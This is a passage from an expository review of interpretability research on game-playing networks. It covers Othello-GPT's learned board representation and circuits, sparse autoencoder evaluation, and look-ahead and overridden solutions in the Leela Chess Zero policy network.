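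Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the model's representations. They also found character sequences that disrupt the count and cause mistakes, which they describe as visual illusions for a language model. These mistakes, like the predicted errors in GPT-2 small's handling of names, are evidence that the account describes something the model relies on.

Later studies suggest that the geometry is not universal. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B, using bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. They found such curves when the quantity could be read from the token itself. Tasks that required combining information from several positions, or extracting meaning, gave more complicated or incoherent shapes. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a tidy curve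 for counting characters, even though that task also combines information from many positions, so the geometry may depend on the model and its training as well as on the task. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the line-breaking test on openly available models and found that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts the breaks.

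## What does a network trained on Othello moves compute?

When a language model adds numbers or breaks lines, researchers have to guess which quantities it tracks, but in a board game they know in advance to look for the position. A short program can calculate the position from the rules and the moves so far, so researchers can check every square. A network that reads only a list of moves isn't given the position, so if its activations encode it, the network must have computed it.

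In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda recommends studying circuits in a network trained on Othello. The network is less simplified than most toy networks, and he expected an interesting division of labour, with many early circuits together computing the state of the board and many later ones using it.

### The game and the network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A legal move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the mover's discs. The line can be horizontal, vertical or diagonal, and every trapped disc flips to the mover's colour. For example, if white has discs on B4 and C4 and black has one on D4, black can play A4, which turns B4 and C4 black. A player with no legal move has to pass.

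In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from the moves so far. It has eight layers and about 25 million weights. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, and nothing in the input indicates which squares are neighbours. The main version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, so the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability. This version therefore learned which moves are legal but not how to win.

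The trained network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy on data that excluded games opening with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%.

### Finding the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to read each square's state (black, white or empty) from the residual stream. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, only modestly better than the 27% to 29% they had on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer of ReLU neurons did much better, with an error rate of 1.7% after the seventh layer and 4.6% after the eighth. These probes were wrong about a quarter of the time on an untrained network, so their extra power alone doesn't explain the result.

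To test whether the network uses this information, the team chose a square and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output for that square changed to a different state. They repeated this at every layer from the fourth onwards. They then compared the network's top N predictions with the N legal moves on the altered board, counting both legal moves it missed and illegal moves it included as errors. The average number of errors was 2.68 without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Training included no such boards, so the network can't have memorised the answers.

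The same method shows which squares matter for a prediction. In the network trained on random games, these were mostly the squares needed to make the predicted move legal. Li and colleagues also trained a network on games from human championships. Many other squares mattered in that network too, as one would expect if it had learned some strategy.

### Why "mine or yours" made the difference

Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in an essentially nonlinear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) attributed this result to the labels used to train the probes. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg trained linear probes on the same network to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The table shows the accuracy of each kind of probe at three points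 in the residual stream.

| Probe | Earliest point | Middle | Near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 99.0% | 99.6% |

A linear probe can't reliably read a disc's colour because the colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when m × t = +1 and white when m × t = −1. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum such as am + bt + c, and no weighted sum separates the black combinations, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), from the other two. A small nonlinear probe can compute the product. Over a whole game, about half the squares are empty, so a linear probe that identified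 every empty square and was right half the time about the colour of discs would be about 75% accurate overall, almost exactly what Nanda and colleagues measured.

The new labels also suit the game because both players follow the same rule, so a network that represents the board in terms of "mine" and "yours" can use the same neurons on every turn. As with multiplication mod 113, the representation looked complicated until researchers described it in the right terms.

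Editing the network's representation of the board also became simpler. To turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" direction to the residual stream at every layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as gradient descent. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left an average of 0.02 errors.

Later work has repeated the main finding. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) tested it in several other language models, and researchers have found similar board representations in networks trained on chess.

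### How the network keeps track of the discs

Empty squares are easy to track because a square stays occupied once someone has played there, so the network only has to record which moves have occurred. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer do this by copying each move to later positions. The vector they write for a given move points almost directly away from the "empty" direction for that square, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86, where −1 means exactly opposite. A probe distinguished empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before the first attention layer and 98.9% just after it.

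Colours are harder because a disc can flip many times. An ordinary program would update the board after each move, but eight layers are too few for up to 59 successive updates, the same limit that transformers face with finite automata. Nanda and colleagues did find directions that represent "this disc has just flipped", and subtracting one made the network predict moves largely as if the flip had not happened. The average number of errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

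Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, proposes that attention makes a rough first estimate of the board by copying each disc's colour from earlier positions in the game. Most heads attend either to positions an even number of moves back or to positions an odd number back. Because "mine" refers to the player to move, labels copied from an odd distance have to be swapped, while those from an even distance stay the same. The heads' weights largely fit this pattern. The heads also attend less to distant moves, and they copy a colour more strongly from a position where the disc had just flipped. The result is roughly the disc's colour after its most recent flip.

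In one of Maar's examples, the network represented D3 as white after move 18, although the disc there had flipped to black at move 16. At the next move, attention retrieved the colour from move 16 and corrected the mistake. To measure how much this account explains, Maar reduced the input to the attention layers to a few directions, mainly those for "mine", "yours" and "flipped". A probe then read colours from the attention output, and these matched the original readings 81.8% of the time. Maar calls the circuit a rough approximation of something more complicated.

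The MLP layers then have to apply the latest flips. In 2024, Lin and colleagues argued that the network does this with a "bag of heuristics", much like the one other researchers proposed for addition in language models. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one neuron from that work. If a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards that player's colour.

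This rule is right in the example at the start of this section, where black plays A4 and captures B4 and C4. But it ignores the colours of the discs. If B4 was black and C4 white, playing A4 flips nothing on that line, yet the neuron still pushes the network's estimate of C4 towards the wrong colour, and other neurons have to outweigh it. On this account, the network computes flips by adding together many local rules that are usually right, rather than by following a general procedure, and the sum gives an accurate board.

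Maar's results partly contradict this. He found neurons that seemed to detect particular flips, such as one that responds when a move flips D3 along a diagonal ending at C2. He then wrote many exact rules, each specifying the disc at the end of the line, the direction and the number of discs to flip, and matched neurons to them. For each move, he kept only the neurons whose rules applied and fixed the rest at their averages. The network flipped discs no better than when he fixed all the neurons, except in later layers, where many neurons were left unfixed. He describes this as mild evidence against the heuristics account and says he can't exclude a bug. The test may also have been too strict, since a neuron like the one for A4 follows a looser rule than any on his list.

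### From the board to legal moves

The rules are clearer in the later layers, where the network computes which moves are legal. Singh and colleagues automated the search for these rules with decision trees, which predict a value from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. For each MLP neuron, they trained a tree to predict the neuron's activation from the state of every square, the latest move and the discs it flipped. Each tree used at most four questions in a row. In a typical rule, a square is empty, the next square along a diagonal has an opponent's disc, and the one after that has the player's own, so a move to the empty square is legal.

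In layer 5 (the sixth of eight, counting from 0), the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. When Singh and colleagues replaced such neurons with their trees' predictions, the network still chose legal moves with high accuracy. Removing the neurons or fixing them at their average values seriously reduced that accuracy, especially in layers 5 and 6.

They also tested whether the neurons handle the specific patterns their trees describe. For each square, they picked one diagonal pattern and one row or column pattern, either of which makes a move there legal. They removed the neurons associated with one pattern, then looked at positions where only that pattern made the move legal and positions where only the other did. The first row of the table below counts the cases where the move lost over 99% of its original probability, and the second row counts those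 where it lost over 90%. Both rows exclude the 12 playable squares nearest the centre.

| Outcome after removing the neurons | Targeted pattern | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Probability below 1% of original | 0.077 | 0.0076 |
| Probability below 10% of original | 0.344 | 0.079 |

The tenfold difference in the first row is good evidence that the neurons do what their trees describe. But in more than nine out of ten cases the move kept more than 1% of its probability, so the network must have other ways of recognising the same pattern. Including the central squares changes the first-row figures to 0.058 and 0.015, perhaps because more of the computation for those squares is shared among neurons.

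The trees miss both rules that need more than four conditions and computations that spread over many neurons. Singh and colleagues also note that the trees leave out circuits like Maar's, which use attention to carry changes of ownership from one move to another.

The network doesn't always finish computing the board state before it finds the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the correct moves often became the top predictions at an earlier layer than the one where their probes could first decode the whole board correctly. This was true even when they checked only the squares that make each move legal. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a cruder rule may be enough to predict them. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions at this stage, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network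 therefore seems to use both the board state and a cruder rule.

By the grades used earlier, this work locates much of the computation and describes many of its parts, but nobody has yet combined the attention circuits and the neurons' rules into a procedure that accounts for the network's accuracy.

### Do sparse autoencoders recover the board?

Because the board state is known, Othello-GPT can also be used to test sparse autoencoders, which are meant to find a network's features without labels. In 2024, Huben and colleagues reported that their autoencoders had found only 9 of 180 board-state features, a discouraging early result.

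In the same year, Karvonen and colleagues introduced two scores for judging autoencoders on board games. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) use both in *From States to Dynamics*. Each score is based on F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct (precision) with the share of true cases detected (recall).

- *Coverage* tests whether single features match single facts about the board, such as "B4 is mine". It takes the best feature for each fact, calculates that feature's F1, and averages over all the facts.
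- *Board reconstruction* tests the dictionary as a whole. It labels each feature with the facts it predicts with at least 95% precision, rebuilds the board from the labels of all active features, and calculates F1 for the result.

A feature that responds only when B4 is mine and B5 is empty would score poorly on coverage, because it misses many cases where B4 is mine. It would still help with reconstruction, since several such features can together account for all those cases. Cao and colleagues compared eight autoencoder designs with similar numbers of active features, and reconstruction scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. Coverage peaked near 0.5, but it could not exceed 0.67 in their version, because they excluded facts about empty squares from the search and still counted them in the average.

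An autoencoder can work and still have low coverage, because coverage is based on single squares. The network also represents patterns that make moves legal, and features for those patterns would add little to the score.

The directions for single squares may not be the most basic description anyway. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found that they share a common structure. Their probe learns one vector r_s for each square and one vector f_c for each state, and scores the combination as

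r_sᵀ M(h) f_c,

where M(h) is a matrix that depends linearly on the activation h. Because of this linearity, each pair of square and state still corresponds to a single direction in the activations, and Lee and colleagues could recover the ordinary linear probes from their own. The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board, which the network never received as input. In Cao and colleagues' replication, this kind of probe reached 99.2% accuracy with 58% as many parameters as ordinary linear probes, which reached 99.4%. The network's code for the board is therefore more systematic than a list of unrelated directions, one for each state of each square.

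### One network, two sets of rules

A network that has learned two similar games could keep a separate board for each or use one board for both. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks with Othello-GPT's architecture on equal mixtures of ordinary Othello and one of three variants:

- In *NoMidFlip*, a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line. The two games stay identical until a move traps three or more discs in a row.
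- In *DelFlank*, trapped discs disappear from the board, and a player may move to any square next to one of their own discs.
- *Iago* is ordinary Othello with the tokens for the squares scrambled.

The networks mostly used the same representation of the board across games. Directions from a probe trained on one game could edit the board in the other almost as well as that game's own directions. Iago is Othello with the squares renamed, and the average cosine similarity between the two games' directions was only 0.03. After the best possible rotation it was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way. Applying one such rotation to the activations during an ordinary Othello game made the network predict the matching Iago moves almost perfectly. This worked at every layer except the last, which suggests that the network represented both games in a form that didn't depend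 on the names of the squares.

Sharing causes a problem when a sequence of moves is legal in both Othello and NoMidFlip but leads to different boards. Chawla and colleagues traced how the network selects between the games. The MLP in the fourth layer writes a signal about squares where the boards differ and almost nothing about the others. One attention head in the fifth layer passes this signal to that layer's MLP.

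One test of this circuit used moves that are legal in only one of the two games. On ambiguous sequences, Othello's share of the probability on such moves was 0.48. Steering the circuit towards Othello raised the share to 0.68, and steering it towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 0.01. Steering the next most important head in the same layer had no effect. Removing the circuit made moves that are legal only in the wrong game about 100 times more likely. An ordinary accuracy test would have missed most of the circuit's function, because the total probability of legal moves fell only from 0.999 to 0.964.

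The network trained on Othello and DelFlank behaved differently. DelFlank allows so many move sequences that a long one legal in both games almost certainly comes from an Othello game. On these sequences, probes read the Othello board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67%. The network represented the game as Othello early, and researchers had to intervene in the second or third layer to change this. These results come from a single architecture and pairs of games in equal proportions, so other mixtures may lead to different arrangements.

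### Does Othello-GPT have a world model?

Much of the interest in Othello-GPT comes from a larger dispute about whether networks trained to predict sequences learn a model of the world or only surface statistics. The dispute is partly about what "world model" means. Chawla and colleagues use the term for an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state. In reinforcement learning, it usually means something that predicts how the state will change. Othello-GPT has a world model in the first sense even if it computes the board with a bag of heuristics, because that definition doesn't specify how the network computes the representation.

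High probe accuracy can also be misleading, because many squares are empty and many discs never change colour, so one can often guess a square's state without following the game. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the Othello probes with simple summaries of the moves that ignore flipping. The most detailed summary amounts to the board as it would look if no disc had flipped. The paper concludes that the case for a world model is strongest when the labels are "mine" and "yours".

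There is weaker evidence that the network trained on championship games has a world model. If two openings lead to the same position with the same player to move, the same moves are legal next. According to Cao and colleagues, Vafa and colleagues showed in 2024 that this network can predict a move after one opening but treat it as illegal after another that leads to the same board. When they replaced even a small fraction of the network's moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The network trained on random games did not have these problems.

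Cao and colleagues take this to show that a network can predict legal moves and represent the board almost perfectly while probably relying on memorised sequences. But Li and colleagues had already found that the championship network did worse on both measures. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and even their best probes misclassified at least 9.4% of its squares. It was trained on about 112,000 games, compared with 20 million for the other version, and expert games cover a much narrower range of positions. The comparison doesn't show which of these differences caused the worse results.

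Even the network trained on random games occasionally makes illegal moves. Cao and colleagues had it play 1,000 games against itself, choosing moves according to its predicted probabilities. In 885 games every move was legal, and overall about one move in 500 was illegal. To check that the network's internal board follows the rules, they also compared moves that flip exactly one disc with other legal moves from the same position that do not flip that disc. The network's representation of the disc changed colour only after the moves that flip it.

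They then inserted illegal moves into games to test whether the activations reveal them. A linear probe ranked an illegal move as more suspicious than a legal one 94% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Another method, which needs no labelled examples, measures how much the activations change from one turn to the next, since they tend to change unusually little around an illegal move. It ranked the pair correctly 68% of the time, or 75% using features from the best autoencoder. These are correlations, and nobody has yet shown that the network uses this information.

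Another objection is that, on one natural definition of a world model, editing a single stage of the computation should be enough to change it, but the most effective edits to Othello-GPT change several layers. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the layer after an edit sometimes restored the original disc. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) replies that the residual stream works like scratch paper, which the layers read from and write on as they go. A probe can read the board from one layer, but controlling the network's representation of the board may require changing every layer that later parts use. Editing one layer also has some effect, which fits this explanation.

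The broadest claims go further than the experiments. In 2023, the AI researcher Andrew Ng cited the Othello work as support for the view that large language models build world models and, in a qualified sense, understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board, and that this counts as "understanding" if the word means no more than that. But using a world model learned in training is different from being able to build a new one. The networks in *MetaOthello* choose between two sets of rules they learned in training, and none of these experiments tests whether they could work out a third set from the moves of a game in progress.

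## Does a chess network look ahead?

Othello-GPT has to work out the board from a list of moves. A chess network that receives the board directly could instead use its layers to look a few moves ahead. Researchers have looked for this in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that volunteers modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero.

The full engine combines a neural network with a search program. The network has a policy output, which gives a probability for every legal move, and a value output, which forecasts the result of the game. The search program tries many sequences of moves, using the policy to decide which moves to explore and the value to judge the positions it reaches. It then plays the move it has explored most.

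The policy plays well even without the search. A bot that picked moves from a Leela policy alone reached a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess, far better than most amateurs. Lc0 (2024), the team behind the engine, found that the policy of BT4, its latest network at the time, solved more hard Lichess puzzles than a 270-million-parameter DeepMind network that evaluated the position after every legal move. A network could play this well by learning a huge number of patterns, much like the heuristics that some researchers found in language models' arithmetic. It could also look ahead, as human players and hand-written engines do, but within its own layers. Looking ahead would help in training, because the policy learns to predict which moves a search would favour.

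In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested for look-ahead in a Leela network, a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It has one token for each of the 64 squares, and every square can attend to every other. The logit for a move depends only on the final vectors at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. The researchers guessed that the network might also store information about future moves on the squares involved in them.

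*Look-ahead* here means that the network represents a later move in the best line of play and uses this representation to choose its current move. Tree search must also follow several lines and compare where they lead. A network that examined one promising sacrifice, and played a safe move if the sacrifice didn't work, would be looking ahead without searching.

### Choosing positions where look-ahead should matter

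In one of the study's examples, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The knight move looks good only if one foresees the rook move. The study counts a move by either player as one move, so the rook move, called the follow-up below, is the third in the line.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

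- A much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, gave none of the player's moves in the line more than 10% probability.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the reply was easy to predict.

About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) were left. The results therefore apply to difficult, forcing positions that Leela solves, and don't show how often it looks ahead in an ordinary game. The selection also favours sacrifices. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, compared with 47% of the original set. Most of the effects below are considerably weaker in the other 17%.

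### Three kinds of evidence

The first experiment was activation patching. For each puzzle, the researchers generated a few hundred slightly altered boards by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They chose one that made Leela reject the winning move but hardly changed the weak network's output. This alteration should affect whatever Leela computes that the weak network doesn't. They then copied activations from the altered board into a run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time.

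They measured the drop in the log odds of the right move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. In early layers, patching the altered square had the largest effect, and in late layers patching the first move's destination did, as expected from the network's design. In the middle layers, patching the follow-up's destination also had a large effect. In layer 10, it lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

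The destination of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect, even when it differed from the first move's. Jenner and colleagues don't know why. The replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to need much computation, or hiding the best reply may not make the first move look any worse.

The second experiment looked for how information about the follow-up could reach the first move. When the team patched attention heads one at a time, L12H12 had the largest effect. This head often attends from the first move's destination to the follow-up's destination, so in the example it would carry information from h4 to g6. In 29.8% of puzzles, this attention weight was the largest of the head's 4,096.

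Setting that one weight to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The network computes about 1.5 million attention weights for each position, so such a large effect from a single one is remarkable. However, in puzzles where the opponent replies on a different square, the other 4,095 weights mattered more, so the head may do something else in those puzzles.

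Other heads seem to compute the moves a piece could make after the follow-up. Jenner and colleagues identified 78 of the network's 360 heads whose attention resembles the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In the example, the rook heads could carry information from h4 to the squares a rook there would attack. In puzzles with longer lines, the team took the heads for the piece making the follow-up and blocked attention to its destination from every square except the one it left. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Doing the same in the heads for other pieces, or blocking attention to a random square instead, had little effect.

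Heads like these may rely on shortcuts. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024) describes a head in BT4 that tracks which opposing pieces can move to a given square. In one position, it treats a black knight on d4 as able to reach f6, though a knight can't make that move. The team guesses that each square records which kinds of piece can reach it, and the head then attends to any piece of those kinds that is a knight's, bishop's or rook's move away. This would explain the mistake, because another black knight and a black bishop could reach f6, and the knight on d4 is on the same diagonal as f6.

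Jenner and colleagues' third piece of evidence came from a probe that predicts the follow-up's destination. If h_y is the activation vector at square y and h_g the vector at the first move's destination, the probe scores each square as

(Uh_y) · (Vh_g),

where U and V are learned matrices. This copies the way an attention head compares two squares. After layer 12 the probe picked the right square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The patching and attention experiments show that Leela also uses information stored on that square.

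### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) repeated these experiments on lines of up to seven moves (four by the player and three by the opponent). Probes could still find the destination of the player's third move, the fifth in the line. For the seventh move's destination, they did only slightly better than probes on a random network, and patching that square had a small effect. Leela's look-ahead therefore seems to fade out at about seven moves.

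Cruz also found large differences when sorting the puzzles by which moves share a destination. A later move's destination mattered most if the opponent had just captured the piece the player moved and the player's next move went elsewhere. It mattered least if the player's next move landed where the opponent had just moved. This ordering held for the third and fifth moves, but only roughly for the seventh. L12H12 also carried information back from the fifth move in many of the lines where that move mattered. The network thus seems to reuse some of the same mechanisms at different distances. But the mechanism varies between lines, since L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate and another head, L12H17, matters more when it doesn't.

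To test whether Leela considers more than one line, Cruz searched about four million puzzles and found only 609 positions where the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and predicted how each line would continue with high confidence. Patching the destination square of the follow-up move in one line often made the other line's first move more likely. This shows that information about both lines affects the choice, but it is weak evidence that the network compares them. The probabilities of all moves add up to 1, so lowering one move's probability raises the other's even if the network assesses them separately. L12H12 also seemed to handle each line independently.

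Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network might have learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 works when the king is in the corner, a rook can reach h4 and nothing can block the check. It would need information about h4 to apply this pattern, so patching that square would affect its output even without planning. But a general procedure for following moves should handle combinations unlike any in training, while a collection of patterns would need many examples of each kind. The heads that Leela uses across many puzzles suggest some generality, but nobody has tested this by withholding a type of combination from training.

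### Forgotten puzzles

Leela may not play the move it finds by looking ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) discovered this in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* by adapting the logit lens to the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. For each layer, they switched off everything the later layers add, kept the rescaling steps that the output needs, and passed the vectors for all 64 squares to the policy output to get a complete set of move probabilities.

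Researchers had versions of the network that stopped at different layers play chess against one another. The version that stopped after the sixth layer had a rating of 993, the one that stopped after the eleventh had 1082, and the full network had 2268, so most of the improvement came in the last few layers. The type of move ranked highest also changed between versions. In one mate-in-two that the full network solves, queen moves ranked highest in the earliest versions, followed in later versions by captures, then checks, then a quiet rook move, and only at the end by the winning knight sacrifice.

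In other puzzles, a middle layer favors the winning move but the final output doesn't. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. They used Jenner and colleagues' selection criteria, except that the network had to miss the first move after an earlier layer had found it. The network also had to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the preceding moves had been played, so it could follow the winning line after the first move. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones under the original criteria.

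About 77% of the forgotten moves give check, 78% are captures, and 87% of the puzzles involve a sacrifice. In 68% of cases the network chose a quiet move instead. Almost half the lines end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two. When the researchers played out both moves, the network's own value output was higher after the correct move than after the network's choice in 97% of puzzles.

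An early layer might find such moves by luck, because it favors checks and captures, and these solve many puzzles. The team therefore repeated the three look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles.

- Patching the follow-up's destination again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, although somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles.
- Cutting the single attention link in L12H12 lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles. In one mate-in-two, the move's probability fell from 5.8% to 1.0%.
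- Probes found the follow-up with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

The look-ahead mechanism is therefore still active, and the output still depends on it to some extent. It is less certain that look-ahead produced the solution in every case. The team selected forgotten puzzles where patching indicated look-ahead and the right move still ranked first after the second-to-last layer. Cutting the L12H12 link knocked the move out of first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. In the rest, other heads may have carried the information, or simpler preferences may have been enough.

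Layers near the end of the network then override the solution. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last attention layer, so only the last MLP layer could have displaced it. Because the replacements were so often quiet moves, Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned a preference for safety.

To measure such preferences, they used scores from Stockfish 8, a conventional engine with hand-written formulas for king safety, threats and other chess concepts. McGrath and colleagues had earlier trained linear probes to find human chess concepts in AlphaZero, and Schut and colleagues later extracted concepts specific to AlphaZero that people could learn. Sandmann and colleagues asked which concepts each layer's choice of moves favours. For a concept c, they calculated

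Σ (probability of move m) × (change in c caused by m).

If a layer gives 60% to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 40% to one that reduces it by 10, the layer's score is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8. Early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats and exposed the opponent's king. Later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

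The team then tried to weaken the preference for safety. They calculated the direction of change in activations that would raise or lower one of these scores in the final output, averaged it over positions from ordinary games, and shifted the activations along it. The best result came from shifting activations at the second-to-last layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, adding 519 solutions and losing 129. Shifting activations along random directions helped much less.

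This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the failures. But with the same change, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, so the change does more than recover solutions the network had already found. Making the network play more boldly helps on puzzles generally, because their answers are often sacrifices. Sandmann and colleagues haven't traced the neurons or weights that carry out the override, and they tested its causes in only one network, although they found forgotten puzzles in several others.

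The training objective doesn't seem to cause these mistakes. The policy learns to match how often a search explores each move, and on the forgotten puzzles that search spent an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. If these positions had occurred in training, the network would have been rewarded for the right answer. The second-to-last layer came closer to that answer than the final layer in 77.5% of cases. A preference for safety probably helps the network in most games and carries over to rare positions where it is wrong. The full engine corrects many of these mistakes given enough search time. On solved puzzles, the final layer makes the engine's search more efficient.

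Jenner and colleagues had studied only puzzles that the network solves, where its look-ahead and its output agree. The forgotten puzzles show that finding an algorithm inside a network, and even showing that the output depends on it, isn't enough to predict the network's move. One also has to know what else influences the output and how strongly. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that a network failed to compute the right one. For example, probes on Gemma 2 2B could often read the correct digit of a sum that the model got wrong.

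### Tracing one move through the network

All this leaves most of the computation unexplained. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to follow it from the board to the chosen move in BT4, which has 15 layers and 191 million parameters. They trained a transcoder to imitate each MLP layer, and a similar substitute for each attention layer, made of thousands of very small heads. Each head moves a single number between squares and writes it in one fixed direction. They call both the transcoder units and these heads features. Each substitute has 16,384 features, of which 30 are active on any one square.

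To explain a particular move, they build what they call a *reasoning pathway*:

1. They remove each active feature's contribution in turn and record how much the probability of the move changes.
2. They keep the features with the largest effects, up to 200 in their main example.
3. They remove each of these again, measure how much the later ones change, and draw a connection wherever the change is more than 10%.

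The rules of chess are exact, so a program can check what a feature responds to. The table gives the precision and recall of five features, each treated as a detector of what its proposed description specifies.

| Proposed description | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| Squares the player's knight can reach | 100% | 61.3% |
| Destination of the network's preferred move | 99.2% | 78.7% |
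| Squares an opponent's rook defends along its row | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| Squares where the opponent's queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |

High precision with low recall suggests that a description is too broad. The rook feature is active almost only on defended squares, but it is inactive on about three-quarters of them, so it probably represents something narrower than the rule describes. The descriptions of tactical features are even less reliable.

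In the main example, White can checkmate immediately by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen (Qxh7+). BT4 assigns this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a capture with a pawn (fxg7+) and 26.1% for a queen exchange (Qxd7).

The mate works because a white bishop on d3 supports the queen on h7. Lin and colleagues found three features, in different layers, that carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. Blocking this transfer in all three lowered the probability of Qxh7+ from 28.8% to 23.4%. Pushing the network strongly against the features' directions lowered it to 0.7%, but that is a much more drastic change than removing them.

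The mate also depends on a knight on g7 blocking the black rook on f7 from defending h7. The rook feature in the table was active on g7 but not on h7. When the researchers copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended that square too, later features for a queen attack there disappeared or weakened, and the probability of Qxh7+ fell to 9.3%. This supports the interpretation that the feature represents squares the rook defends.

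Why the network does not strongly favour Qxh7+, a mate in one, is harder to explain. Removing White's g2 pawn, which has no part in the mate, raised the move's probability to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn on the board but removing a feature that detects it raised the probability to 90.6%. The pawn protects White's queen on h3, and the researchers propose that it makes the network treat White's position as secure and so favour a cautious move. Their tests of the intermediate steps give this only modest support. Suppressing a feature linked to the queen's protection raised the probability of Qxh7+ by 3.6 percentage points, compared with the 62-point change they were trying to explain.

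Another pathway is involved in the knight sacrifice from the look-ahead study. Features for a rook attack are active on h4, where the rook will give mate, and a feature in the last layer carries this information back to g6, where the knight lands. Jenner and colleagues found L12H12 in a different network from BT4, so the resemblance suggests that the arrangement is not specific to one set of weights.

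Across many positions, the pathways for a network's top two moves share few features. Lin and colleagues took the 100 most influential features for each move and found that, on average, 7% of the combined set were common to both. The overlap was 1.6% when the network strongly preferred one move and 8.4% when it favoured neither. Removing a feature also affected later features for the same move much more than those for the other. BT4 therefore seems to assess candidate moves largely in parallel, which fits Cruz's finding that L12H12 handles each line separately.

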